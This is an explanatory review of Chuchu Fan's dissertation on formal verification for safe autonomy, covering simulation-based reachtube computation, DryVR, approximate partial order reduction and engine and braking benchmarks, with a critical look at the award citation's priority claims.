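# Chuchu Fan's dissertation on data-driven verification for safe autonomy

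## The safety question and the basic procedure

Chuchu Fan's *Formal methods for safe autonomy* (2019) is a doctoral dissertation in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It is about how to prove that a computer-controlled machine, such as a car, an engine or a satellite, never enters a dangerous state. The university's record dates it 21 November 2019. Sayan Mitra directed the research and chaired the committee, whose other members were Daniel Liberzon, Richard Murray, William Sanders and Mahesh Viswanathan.

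The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, gave the dissertation its 2020 Doctoral Dissertation Award. The award came with 20,000 dollars, and no Illinois PhD graduate had won it before (Ormond, 2021, *Illinois ECE graduate receives prestigious ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award*). ACM published a 184-page book version, *Formal Methods for Safe Autonomy*, in October 2024. Fan is now an associate professor at MIT (Machine Design, *Chuchu Fan*).

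Fan's abstract names four technical contributions:

- An algorithm computes, from a system's equations, a set certain to contain every state the system can reach, and keeps that set as tight as it can be locally.
- A framework that became the tool DryVR verifies systems whose equations are partly missing, by learning from simulations, and gives a probabilistic guarantee.
- Approximate partial order reduction cuts exponentially the number of executions one must explore when the parts of a distributed system can act in many different orders.
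- A design algorithm, which the tool RealSyn implements, finds controllers that steer linear systems with many variables to a goal and away from danger despite disturbances.

### Why testing leaves gaps, and why exact proof is out of reach

A test follows the system from one starting state. Suppose a car may begin to brake at any speed between 20 and 21 metres per second. That range contains uncountably many speeds, and a thousand safe runs check only a thousand of them. Duggirala (2015), in *Dynamic Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, an earlier Illinois dissertation, compares searching for an unsafe run to looking for a needle in a haystack. Dang (2025), in *Book Review*, an assessment of Fan's book, points out that some scenarios always remain untested, and that the rare ones among them often lead to failures.

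The alternative is formal verification, which means writing a mathematical model of the system and proving something about all its behaviours at once. No algorithm can settle the safety question for every realistic model. Controlled machines are usually hybrid systems, which evolve continuously within a mode (such as braking) and switch between modes. A pacemaker model in Duggirala's dissertation has two modes, stimulus on for 5 time units and stimulus off for 20, and the voltage in the heart cell follows different equations in each.

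Duggirala recounts that the safety question is decidable when the only continuous quantities are clocks, but in general becomes undecidable when the quantities can grow at any rate within a fixed interval. Undecidable means that no algorithm can both answer correctly and halt on every input. A real engine is far more complex than either case. Its equations are nonlinear, and nonlinear equations often have no solution formula, so engineers depend on numerical simulation to see what the system does.

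Two weaker guarantees are still possible. A procedure is *sound* if its answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is always right. It is *relatively complete* if it always finishes when the system is unsafe or is safe with some margin. If the system is safe with no margin, the procedure may run forever.

### The bounded-time safety problem

A safety problem consists of the system's dynamics, a closed and bounded set $\Theta$ of starting states, a set $U$ of unsafe states, and a time limit $T$. The dynamics are an equation $\dot x = f(x)$, where $x$ lists the numbers that describe the system's state (such as position, speed and pressure) and $f$ gives their rates of change. The run that starts at $x_0$ is in state $\xi(x_0,t)$ at time $t$. The question is whether $\xi(x_0,t)$ is in $U$ for some $x_0$ in $\Theta$ and some $t$ between 0 and $T$. The answer does not cover what happens after $T$.

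The *reachable set* contains all the states the system can reach from $\Theta$ within the time limit. It usually can't be computed exactly, but an *over-approximation* is often enough. This is a computed set guaranteed to contain the reachable set, and possibly other states. If the over-approximation doesn't intersect $U$, neither does the reachable set. An intersection with $U$ is inconclusive, because it may contain only states outside the reachable set. The over-approximation used here is a *reachtube*, a sequence of time-stamped sets that together contain every run from a set of starting states.

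A model of a system with several modes must also specify when the system may switch between them. In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) use a *transition graph*, a loop-free diagram of the permitted switches and the time intervals in which they may happen. In one of their examples, automatic emergency braking, the code that decides when to brake is fairly clean, and one can read the graph from it. The vehicle itself has hundreds of parameters and is a *black-box component*, which engineers can simulate but whose equations are unavailable. Samples alone cannot give certainty about such a component, but they can give a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), which means that, with high probability over the samples, a learned rule fails on only a small share of cases.

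The designer of a controller can choose part of the system's dynamics, rather than taking them all as given. The controller must usually meet a *reach-avoid specification*, which requires the system to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. The designer may also look for a *certificate*, a function whose properties, once checked, prove that the controlled system is safe or stable.

### Simulate, widen, check, split

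The basic loop predates Fan's dissertation. It comes from Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, and it exploits the fact that runs which start close together stay close for a while. A *discrepancy function* $\beta$ puts a number on "close". It is an upper bound on the distance between two runs over time,

$$\|\xi(x_1,t)-\xi(x_2,t)\| \le \beta(\|x_1-x_2\|,\,t),$$

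and it shrinks to zero as the starting states come together. The runs themselves need not converge. They may fly apart, as long as $\beta$ bounds how fast.

Given such a function, the loop goes as follows.

1. Cover the starting set with finitely many balls of radius $\delta$.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each ball up to time $T$. Ordinary solvers make small numerical errors, so Duggirala and colleagues used a validated solver, which returns a chain of small boxes certain to contain the true run, including the moments between time steps.
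3. Widen each box by the distance that $\beta$ allows for a starting gap of $\delta$. The widened chain is a reachtube for the whole ball.
4. Compare the tube with $U$. If they don't meet, every start in the ball is safe, and the ball can go. If one of the simulation's own boxes, before widening, lies wholly inside $U$, stop and answer "unsafe", with that run as the counterexample.
5. If neither holds, split the ball into smaller ones, shorten the time step, and repeat. Once no balls are left, answer "safe".

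Step 4 needs more care after a mode switch, because the starting set for the new mode is itself an over-approximation and the centre of a ball may be a state the system can never reach. The 2013 algorithm therefore returns "unsafe" only when the widened box also lies inside $U$.

The procedure is sound because every starting state belongs to some ball, and the tube around that ball contains the run from that state. So if no tube intersects $U$, no run enters it. An "unsafe" answer comes with a run that enters $U$.

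Relative completeness depends on shrinking the balls and the time steps. $\beta$ goes to zero as the balls get smaller, and the simulation error goes to zero as the time steps get shorter, so the tubes converge to the true runs. If every run keeps at least some distance $\varepsilon$ from $U$, the tubes eventually become thinner than $\varepsilon$ and the loop ends. If some run enters $U$, and $U$ is an open set (one without its boundary), then all sufficiently close runs enter it too, and eventually one of them starts at the centre of a ball. Because computers have finite precision, C2E2, the tool that Duggirala and colleagues built around the loop, stops when the balls reach a size of $10^{-7}$ and reports that the system is not robust.

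The safety proof requires $\beta$ to be a true upper bound on the distance between runs. Earlier simulation-based work estimated this distance from the runs' sensitivity, roughly the derivative of a run with respect to its starting state. Duggirala and colleagues point out that for nonlinear systems, this estimate can be above or below the true distance. A tube based on it may leave some runs outside, so a "safe" result would not prove that the system is safe.

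### A one-dimensional example

A simple example is a single quantity that decays in proportion to its size, $dx/dt = -x$. It starts somewhere in $[0.9, 1.1]$, values below 0.2 are unsafe, and the time limit is 1. The exact solution from a starting value $x_0$ is $x_0e^{-t}$, so we know the right answer in advance. The lowest run starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.331, well above 0.2, so every run is safe.

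The loop uses a discrepancy function instead of the formula. The easiest one to get comes from a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for all states $x$ and $y$. The gap between two runs then grows at a rate of at most $L$ times the gap, so after time $t$ it is at most $e^{Lt}$ times its initial size. For $f(x)=-x$ the constant is 1, and the bound is the radius times $e^t$.

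One ball with centre 1 and radius 0.1 covers the starting set. The simulated run from its centre falls to 0.368 at time 1, but the bound allows a drift of 0.272, which puts the lower edge of the tube at 0.096. From about $t=0.84$, the tube overlaps the unsafe region while the simulated run stays out of it. The result is inconclusive, so the ball has to be split in two.

| Discrepancy function | Ball (centre, radius) | Run from centre at $t=1$ | Widening | Lower edge |
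|---|---|---|---|---|
| radius × $e^t$ | 1, 0.1 | 0.3679 | 0.2718 | 0.0961 |
| radius × $e^t$ | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.3495 | 0.1359 | 0.2136 |
| radius × $e^t$ | 1.05, 0.05 | 0.3863 | 0.1359 | 0.2504 |
| radius × $e^{-t}$ | 1, 0.1 | 0.3679 | 0.0368 | 0.3311 |

The two smaller balls have lower edges of 0.214 and 0.250, both above 0.2, so the system is safe. The proof took three simulations. The exact bound, radius times $e^{-t}$, would have needed only one, because it gives a lower edge of 0.331 without any splitting. The Lipschitz bound is much looser because $L$ depends on the size of the slope of $f$ but not its sign, so the bound grows over time even though runs of this system move closer together.

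Changing the threshold produces the loop's other outcomes. If values below 0.36 are unsafe, the first run ends just above them, at 0.368, but after one split the run from 0.95 ends at 0.349 and is a counterexample. If the threshold is 0.33, the system is safe by about 0.001, and proving this with the Lipschitz bound requires halving the radius of the lowest balls eight times, to below 0.0005. If the threshold is exactly $0.9/e$, where the lowest run ends, the system is still safe but has no margin. The lower edge of the lowest tube is then always below the threshold by about 2.35 times the ball's radius, so the splitting never stops.

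### What a loose bound costs

Duggirala and colleagues measured the same effect on a circuit with a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The current starts between 3 and 5, and is unsafe if it exceeds 3 between times 1 and 1.2. The proof started with balls of radius 0.1 and took 70 runs with the Lipschitz bound. It took only 10 with either of two tighter bounds, which they derived from certificates that control theorists use to show that neighbouring runs converge. Ten balls of radius 0.1 are just enough to cover the starting interval, so the tighter bounds needed no splitting.

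Over longer times the Lipschitz bound becomes useless. Duggirala calculates that for this circuit it allows two runs to be nearly five trillion times as far apart after 10 time units as they were at the start, although they actually converge. Adding variables makes the problem worse, because halving the radius of the balls multiplies their number by about $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 64 for six variables.

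Given a good bound, the 2013 tool was fast. It verified a two-variable model of a jet engine compressor from 36 simulations in 1.56 seconds, compared with 10.54 seconds for Flow* and 56.57 seconds for Ariadne, two established tools that compute reachable sets without simulations. On a six-variable tracking problem, it took 3.68 seconds, while Flow* took 48.63 and Ariadne took 763.32. These times cover computing and checking the tubes, but not finding the discrepancy function, which someone had to do first.

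Duggirala and colleagues regarded computing such a bound as intractable for general systems, and asked users to annotate each mode with one, much as programmers annotate a loop with an invariant (a condition that stays true on every pass). They also offered an automatic search for certain forms of the function, but it was not guaranteed to succeed on nonlinear equations.

This history casts some doubt on the award citation. ACM's *Chuchu Fan* credits the dissertation with the first data-driven algorithms for verifying nonlinear hybrid systems over bounded time using sensitivity analysis. Yet the 2013 paper, which Fan did not co-write, already had a sound and relatively complete procedure for nonlinear systems that switch modes within given time intervals. In the dissertation's abstract, Fan makes the narrower and more defensible claim of presenting the first algorithm to over-approximate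 the reachable sets of general nonlinear models with a guarantee of locally optimal tightness.

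## Verifying a system whose equations are known

The 2013 loop was automatic except that a person had to find the discrepancy function. Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, automated this step for systems whose equations are available. Their algorithm, ComputeLDF, follows a simulated run and, at each time step, bounds how fast neighbouring runs can separate. LDF stands for "local discrepancy function", local because the bound holds only for runs that start in one particular ball.

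### A new rate for every time step

ComputeLDF uses only the states that runs can occupy during one short step, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to hold across the whole state space. It needs the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of the $i$-th rate of change with respect to the $j$-th variable. The largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian's symmetric part, $(J_f+J_f^T)/2$, is the fastest relative rate at which a tiny gap between runs can grow at $x$. If this eigenvalue is negative, all tiny gaps there are shrinking.

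Suppose a step lasts $\tau$ and starts with the tube extending a distance $\Delta$ around the simulation's box, which is at most $\epsilon$ across. The algorithm then does the following.

1. Widen this stretch of the simulation by $(\Delta+\epsilon)e^{L\tau}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The result, $S$, is a coarse enclosure of everywhere the runs can be during the step.
2. Compute the Jacobian $J$ at the centre of $S$, and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of its symmetric part.
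3. Find an upper bound $e$ on how far $J_f(x)+J_f(x)^T$ can differ, in matrix norm, from $J+J^T$ anywhere in $S$.
4. Set the rate for this step to $b=\lambda+e/2$.
5. Replace $\Delta$ by $(\Delta+\epsilon)e^{b\tau}$ and go on to the next step.

Using the Lipschitz constant loosens the bound only slightly, because the constant is needed only to ensure that $S$ contains the runs for one step, and $e^{L\tau}$ is close to 1 when $\tau$ is small. The growth that carries over to the next step comes from $b$.

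To see why the bound holds, let $y$ be the gap between two runs. Then $\dot y = Ay$, where $A$ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line between them. $S$ is convex and contains both runs, so it contains that line too, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y\|^2 = y^T(A+A^T)y \le 2b\,\|y\|^2.$$

The gap therefore grows by a factor of at most $e^{b\tau}$ during the step. The inequality requires $b$ to be at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part everywhere in $S$. Step 3 ensures this, because adding a symmetric matrix $E$ to another symmetric matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most the norm of $E$. Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives a bound proportional to the initial gap. The bound goes to zero as the initial gap does, so the loop stays sound and relatively complete.

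For the decay example $dx/dt=-x$, the Jacobian is $-1$ everywhere, so ComputeLDF finds the exact bound, radius times $e^{-t}$. The error term matters when the equation is nonlinear. An example is $dx/dt=-x^2$ with a starting ball of centre 1 and radius 0.1, a single time step of 0.1, and the Lipschitz constant $L=3$, which is valid for states between 0 and 1.5. Ignoring numerical error, the simulated run falls from 1 to 0.909. Widening this range by $0.1e^{0.3}=0.135$ on each side gives $S=[0.774,\,1.135]$. The derivative of $-x^2$ is $-2x$, which is $-1.909$ at the centre of $S$, and the error term adds 0.361, so $b=-1.548$ and the new radius is 0.0857. The exact solution starting from 0.9 ends 0.0834 from the simulated run, just inside this bound. Using $L$ alone would have given a radius of 0.135.

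### Changing coordinates

The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part can be positive even when runs never drift apart. Fan and Mitra's example is the oscillator

$$\dot x=\begin{bmatrix}0&3\\-1&0\end{bmatrix}x.$$

The symmetric part of this matrix has eigenvalues 1 and $-1$, so the plain algorithm allows the gap between two runs to grow by a factor of $e^t$, which is about 22,000 at $t=10$. The runs actually follow ellipses $x_1^2+3x_2^2=\text{constant}$, each $\sqrt3$ times as long as it is wide. The gap follows such an ellipse too, so it can grow by a factor of at most $\sqrt3$ as it moves from the short axis to the long one.

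Stretching the $x_2$ axis by $\sqrt3$ turns the ellipses into circles. In the new coordinates the gap never changes length, so the rate is 0. Converting back to the original coordinates multiplies the bound by the condition number of the transformation, here $\sqrt3$. The bound is then $\sqrt3$ times the initial gap at all times.

For a nonlinear system, the best coordinates change along the run, and each change multiplies the bound by another condition number. Ten changes with a condition number of $\sqrt3$ each would multiply the bound by 243. The user therefore has to choose how many time steps to cover with one set of coordinates.

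### Benchmarks

Fan and Mitra compared a Matlab prototype with Flow* and HyCreate, another tool that computes reachable sets. They placed the unsafe sets close to the reachable states so that the proofs would need many splits, and they stopped any run that reached 30 minutes. The running times below are for verifying behavior up to time 10.

| System (number of variables) | ComputeLDF with coordinate change | ComputeLDF without | Flow* | HyCreate |
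|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 9 runs, 0.38 s | 61 runs, 2.01 s | 11.2 s | 2.78 s |
| Brusselator (2) | 21 runs, 1.01 s | 85 runs, 2.79 s | 11.8 s | 1.84 s |
| Lorenz attractor (3) | 570 runs, 14.0 s | 3,105 runs, 72.0 s | 53.4 s | timed out |
| Robot arm (4) | 81 runs, 4.66 s | 1,159 runs, 47.9 s | 169 s | over 300 s |
| Sinusoidal tracking (6) | 185 runs, 13.2 s | 753 runs, 97.0 s | 258 s | over 300 s |
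| Fixed-wing drone (7) | 321 runs, 20.8 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Helicopter, linear (28) | 585 runs, 67.7 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |

Much of the advantage comes from the coordinate change. Without it, ComputeLDF is slower than HyCreate on the Brusselator and slower than Flow* on the Lorenz attractor, and it can't finish the two largest models.

The comparison also makes the prototype look somewhat better than it is. Its users had to supply the Jacobian, a Lipschitz bound and a function for maximising the error terms, while Flow* and HyCreate need only the differential equations. Those two tools also handle hybrid systems, which the prototype did not. Fan and Mitra used the error tolerance of Matlab's ordinary solver as the bound on simulation error. The solver is designed to meet that tolerance but doesn't guarantee it, so these runs are not quite proofs, although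 the theorem is rigorous.

In tests on the robot arm, the number of runs needed depended on the safety margin. With starting states in a set 0.2 across, proving that the arm's angle stays below 3 took 5 runs, and proving that it stays below 2.15 took 161. With a limit of 2.14 the arm is unsafe, and the loop needed 45 runs to find a counterexample. With a limit of 2.1, the first run was a counterexample. The number of runs also depends on the size of the starting set. For the drone, a set 20 across needed one run, while a set 50 across needed 24,001 runs, which took 25 minutes.

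### What "locally optimal" means

ComputeLDF widens a run equally in every direction, and its error term is crude. *Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems* (Fan, Kapinski and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems. Its method measures the distance between states with the norm $\|y\|_M=\sqrt{y^TMy}$, where $M$ is an adjustable positive definite matrix. The states within a fixed distance of a point on the run form an ellipsoid, which can be narrow in one direction and wide in another.

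For each step the algorithm first finds the lowest and highest value of every entry of the Jacobian over $S$. It then looks for the matrix $M$ and the smallest number $\gamma$ such that

$$A^TM+MA\preceq\gamma M$$

for every matrix $A$ whose entries lie within those limits. (The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue.) Gaps measured with $M$ then grow by at most $e^{\gamma t/2}$. "Locally optimal" means that, for this step and these limits on the Jacobian, no other ellipsoidal ruler gives a lower rate.

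This is much weaker than saying that the tube is as small as possible. The limits on the Jacobian may be loose. When $M$ changes between steps, the new ellipsoid has to enclose the old one, which adds some volume. The algorithm also keeps the old $M$ for as long as it is good enough, to save computation, and the numerical search may stop short of the true minimum. None of this affects soundness, because any $M$ and $\gamma$ that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound.

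The paper works through an example with $\dot v=(v^2+w^2)/2$ and $\dot w=-v$, for $v$ between $-2$ and $-1$ and $w$ between 2 and 3. ComputeLDF without a coordinate change gives a growth rate of 1.018. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part over this region is 0.618, so the crude error term accounts for part of the excess. The new method lowers the rate to $-0.3$ by using a better measure of distance, and the negative rate means that the runs are converging.

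The drawback is the number of inequalities to solve. Only the matrices whose entries are all at their upper or lower limits need checking, but if $k$ entries of the Jacobian vary, there are $2^k$ such matrices, which is 1,024 for ten entries and over a million for twenty. A faster version solves one inequality, for the matrix in the middle of the range, and adds an error term to account for the rest. In the example, it gives a rate of 0.308, which is better than ComputeLDF's but no longer shows convergence. Fan and colleagues used the faster version for their larger test systems, where the rate is optimal only for the middle matrix.

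Even so, the new method gave much tighter results. One test ran a four-variable engine model for 5 time units from a starting set only 0.0004 in diameter. The new method took 4.77 seconds, and its final set had 0.77 times the volume of the starting set. ComputeLDF took only 1.88 seconds, but its final set had 192 times the starting volume. Flow* took 267 seconds, and its final set had 1,886 times the starting volume. Flow* was sometimes more accurate, though. On a seven-variable model of a molecular network, its final set had about a seventh of the volume of the new method's, but it took 355 seconds instead of 7.

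### Toyota's engine controller

In 2014, Toyota engineers published a set of engine-control models as a challenge to verification researchers. Duggirala, Fan and colleagues built ComputeLDF into the C2E2 tool, then took up one of the models in *Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* (2015). The C2E2 version used a validated solver, which avoided the weakness of the Matlab prototype.

The controller must keep the air-fuel ratio near a target, because the ratio affects emissions, fuel efficiency and torque. The target is 14.7 in normal driving and 12.5 when the driver demands power. The model has four modes (startup, normal, power and sensor failure). Polynomial equations govern the intake pressure, the controller's estimate of that pressure, the air-fuel ratio and an internal control variable. The driver sets the throttle angle.

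C2E2 checked ten requirements over 20 time units. It proved seven of them, in 10 to 12 minutes and 50 to 53 runs each, and found counterexamples to the other three in less than a minute. For example, it proved that in normal mode the ratio is within 2 per cent of its target from 1 to 4 time units after the throttle jumps from 0 to 60. After two runs, it found that the ratio can leave this band during startup.

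Fan, Duggirala and colleagues (2015), in *Progress on powertrain verification challenge with C2E2*, report translating the model by hand into a form closer to a hybrid system and partly hand-coding the simulation files. The coordinate change was essential, but its condition number was 20 in startup mode and around 200 in the others. Applying a factor of 200 at every step would have made the tube too wide to be useful, so they changed coordinates only once every 3,000 steps.

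Duggirala and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had verified a model from this set before. The claim is narrower than "Toyota's engine controller is safe":

- The model was the third of three. The first is the most complex, with look-up tables and delayed differential equations, which C2E2 could not handle.
- The proofs cover two families of driver behaviour. In one, the engine starts up and switches to normal mode between times 9.00 and 9.01. In the other, it goes from startup to normal, to power, and back to normal. The main paper describes these as visiting all the modes, but neither sequence, as the companion paper lists them, includes sensor failure.
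- C2E2 could not check the requirements that involve integrals over a run.

Two years later, the hardest model still had only a statistical result. In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017), Roohi, Wang and colleagues simulated the code generated from that model and reached a conclusion about at least 98 per cent of its possible initial operating conditions. Fan and colleagues also returned to powertrain control in 2017, using a black-box simulator. Dang lists satellite rendezvous protocols, along with the engine models, among the applications in Fan's book.

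### Was it the first?

Like the 2013 loop, *Systematic simulation using sensitivity analysis* (2007), by Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, counts against the word "first" in ACM's citation. It proposed establishing safety by simulating a system and widening each run by the size of its sensitivity times the radius of the ball.

This estimate can be too small for nonlinear systems because, as Fan and Mitra explain, it leaves out an error that grows with the square of the radius. It is a valid bound only for linear systems. In the earlier example, $dx/dt=-x^2$, the sensitivity of the run from 1 is 0.826 at time 0.1, so the tube for an initial ball of radius 0.1 has its lower edge at 0.8264. The run from 0.9 is at 0.8257 by then, outside the tube. ComputeLDF puts the lower edge at 0.8234, so its tube contains that run.

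The idea of combining simulation and sensitivity was therefore at least eight years old when ComputeLDF appeared. Fan and Mitra added a way to compute a valid bound automatically for general nonlinear equations. This made the engine result possible, and it is a better basis for the award than a claim to be first.

### When the order of events varies

So far, runs have differed mainly because they start in different states. In a distributed system, they also differ because the computers act in an unpredictable order. If any of three actions can happen at each of nine steps, there are $3^9=19{,}683$ possible sequences, and each would need its own tube.

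Partial order reduction is an established way to cut this number in software verification. If two actions give the same result in either order, only one order needs to be explored. Such exact agreement is rare with physical quantities. *Approximate Partial Order Reduction* (Fan, Huang and Mitra, 2016) relaxes the condition. Two actions are $\varepsilon$-independent if, from any state, swapping them changes the numerical part of the result by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves the discrete part (such as which heaters are on) the same. The algorithm explores one sequence from each class of sequences that such swaps can turn into one another. Credit for the method is shared with Huang's dissertation from the same research group, *Compositional Analysis of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), which also has a chapter on it.

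The tube around the chosen sequence has to be wide enough for the whole class. Each swap introduces a difference of up to $\varepsilon$, and the actions that follow can magnify it. Let $\beta$ be a function that bounds how much any one action can enlarge a gap. Moving an action past $n$ others then changes the final state by at most

$$\varepsilon+\beta(\varepsilon)+\beta(\beta(\varepsilon))+\cdots,$$

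with $n$ terms in all. When the algorithm adds an action to a sequence, it applies that action's own bound to the current radius and adds this sum. If every action shrinks gaps to 0.57 of their size, the sum never exceeds about $2.3\varepsilon$. If actions can double them, eight swaps already cost $255\varepsilon$.

When all the actions are mutually $\varepsilon$-independent, only how many times each one occurs matters. With $k$ actions and $t$ steps there are at most $\binom{t+k-1}{k-1}$ classes, so three actions over nine steps need 55 sequences instead of 19,683.

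Fan and colleagues tried the method on three systems. The largest saving was in a building with three heated rooms. In each round, every room's controller decides once whether to switch its heater on or off, and the controllers can act in any order. Eight rounds allow $6^8$ orders, about 1.7 million. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, a single sequence of 32 actions represented them all, and the computation took 1 millisecond. Enumerating every order from just one starting state took 434 seconds.

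In the second system, three processes repeatedly adjust shared values to bring them close to zero. Over three rounds, the processes can act in 216 different orders. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first process is nearly independent of the other two, but those two are not nearly independent of each other, so the orders within each round fall into two classes. Fan and colleagues report exploring 2 sequences, although two classes in each of three rounds would make 8. The running time fell from 20 milliseconds to 1.

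The third system is a line of cars, each of which accelerates, brakes or cruises. For two cars and ten steps, the algorithm explored at most 43,758 of $9^{10}$ sequences, or about 3.5 billion (the paper misprints this total as 206 trillion). That ratio overstates the reduction because the second car's choice depends on its distance from the first, so only $3^{10}=59{,}049$ runs are possible from any one starting state. The measured times are more informative. The algorithm took 5.1 milliseconds for a whole set of starting states, while enumerating the runs from just one took 2.9 seconds. With four cars, the times were 62.3 milliseconds and 6.2 seconds.

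The method saves little when few actions nearly commute. Raising $\varepsilon$ puts more sequences into each class but widens the tubes, and a wide tube may touch the unsafe set and leave the result inconclusive. Some actions also limit which sequences can be merged. In the heating system, letting time pass is not interchangeable with any switching decision, so sequences can be merged only within a round. The definition is also strict, since a pair of actions must nearly commute from every state. Fan and colleagues suggest requiring this only in the part of the state space that the system visits.

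## Verifying a system known only through a simulator

ComputeLDF needs the system's equations, which are rarely available in usable form for a whole car. Fan and colleagues built DryVR to work instead from a simulator for each mode and a transition graph. DryVR runs the usual loop but learns the discrepancy function from sample runs.

In the emergency braking example, car A cruises towards a stopped car B. Car A has two sensor systems. One triggers the brakes between 1 and 2 seconds into the run, and the other between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The transition graph records these intervals, and the simulator is a vehicle model in the engineering software Simulink.

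### A line above a cloud of points

DryVR assumes that, within one mode, the distance $d(t)$ between two runs is at most $Ke^{\gamma t}$ times their starting distance. Dividing by the starting distance and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{d(t)}{d(0)} \le \gamma t+\ln K.$$

The right side is a straight line with slope $\gamma$ and height $\ln K$ at time 0. Each pair of simulated runs gives one point per recorded time, so to learn a bound, DryVR finds a line with no point above it. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, with only two unknowns, $\gamma$ and $\ln K$. Many lines satisfy the constraints, and a higher line makes a wider tube, so DryVR minimises $\gamma T+\ln K$, the height of the line at the mode's final time $T$.

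For example, suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and its state consists of its position and speed. Two runs start from the same position at 20 and 21 metres per second, and the simulator records them every second for three seconds. The speeds stay 1 metre per second apart while the positions separate by a metre every second, so the distance between the states is $\sqrt{1+t^2}$. At the four recorded times, this distance is 1, 1.41, 2.24 and 3.16, with logarithms 0, 0.35, 0.80 and 1.15. The tightest line through the last logarithm that stays on or above the others also passes through the third, which gives $\gamma=0.347$ and $K=1.12$.

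This bound is wrong for some other pairs. If the faster run also starts 0.3 metres ahead, the distance between the states grows from 1.04 to 3.45, but the learned bound allows only 3.30. The starting states in the single training pair did not differ in the direction that makes the distance grow most.

More runs make such misses rarer. Fan and colleagues tried the method on dozens of modes with complex, nonlinear behaviour. They learned each bound from a few random runs, then simulated 1,000 new ones and checked the bound for every pair at every time point. The bound was correct at 96 per cent of the points with more than 10 training runs, and at over 99.9 per cent with more than 20.

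These percentages are of points rather than runs, so they look stronger than they are. A thousand runs form 499,500 pairs, and each run belongs to only 999 of them. If five runs diverged from all the others during the last tenth of the time, they would violate the bound at just under 0.1 per cent of the points. The score could therefore be 99.9 per cent even if one starting state in 200 led to unusual behaviour.

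### From one mode to the next

The transition graph has no loops, so DryVR can process each mode after all the modes that lead into it. For each mode, it does the following.

1. Learn a bound from runs that begin in the mode's starting set and last as long as the system may stay in the mode.
2. Simulate from that set and widen the runs into a reachtube.
3. For each permitted switch, cut out the part of the tube that falls within the switching interval, and use it as a starting set for the next mode.

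In the braking example, the states in the cruising tube between 1 and 2 seconds become the starting set for one braking mode, and those between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds for the other. If the result is inconclusive, DryVR can split the original starting set, or it can split the switching intervals, which gives the modes that follow smaller starting sets.

DryVR also tries random runs through the graph before it builds any tubes. If one is unsafe, the tool stops and reports it as a counterexample, which doesn't depend on the learned bound.

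Fan and colleagues tested the tool on an engine, an automatic transmission and several driving manoeuvres. In the driving cases, two cars are unsafe if they are less than 2 units apart both along and across the road. All the checks below ran on a laptop.

| Benchmark | Starting range | Answer | Rounds of splitting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powertrain | air-fuel ratio 14.6 to 14.8 | safe | 2 | 217.4 s |
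| A overtakes B | A from −1 to 1, B from 14 to 16 | safe | 4 | 208.4 s |
| A overtakes B | A from −1 to 1, B from 4 to 6.5 | unsafe | 5 | 152.5 s |
| A merges behind B | B from −2 to 2 | safe | 0 | 55.0 s |
| A merges behind B | B from 2 to 10 | unsafe | not given | 38.7 s |
| A overtakes B, with C ahead | B from 14 to 23, C from 36 to 45 | safe | 4 | 197.6 s |
| A overtakes B, with C ahead | B from 14 to 15, C from 16 to 20 | unsafe | not given | 21.3 s |
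| Automatic transmission | engine speed 900 to 1,000 rpm | safe | 2 | 109.2 s |

The powertrain model is less simplified than the one C2E2 handled in 2015. Its air-fuel ratio must stay within 0.1 of the target, starting 4 seconds after the engine enters normal or power mode. In the transmission model, the engine must stay below 4,000 rpm while the car shifts from first gear to fourth. Earlier work on the transmission model had searched for failures, and Fan and colleagues knew of no previous verification result for it.

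In a follow-up study, *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) used DryVR to determine when emergency braking works and how severe the failures are. Two cars travel at 30 metres per second. The lead car brakes, and the follower brakes after a reaction time. The study divided the combinations of gaps from 40 to 50 metres and reaction times from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds into 170 small rectangles. For each rectangle, DryVR either reported that the cars stay at least 2 metres apart or computed an upper bound on the collision speed.

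The bound was 17.5 metres per second for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. The average of all the bounds was 2.86 metres per second, weighted by the probability of each gap and reaction time and assuming the two are independent. In another set of tests, at 22 metres per second and with reaction times of 1.8 to 1.9 seconds, two cars needed a gap of more than 44 metres. Adding a third car raised this to 47 metres between the first two and 49 between the last two. Each scenario took 3 to 5 seconds, so a designer could produce a whole map in under half an hour.

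### Reusing a proof

Fan and colleagues also give two rules for extending a "safe" answer to other transition graphs without computing new tubes.

The first rule is that a system that is safe under a looser graph is also safe under a stricter one, because the looser graph allows every run that the stricter one does. For example, if DryVR finds the braking car safe when it may start braking at any time between 0.5 and 4.5 seconds, the car is also safe when it can start braking only between 1 and 2 seconds or between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds.

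In general, DryVR matches the modes of the two graphs and checks that the looser graph's switching intervals contain the stricter graph's. This check takes polynomial time and never reports coverage falsely, but it can miss some cases where one graph covers the other. An exact test exists, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

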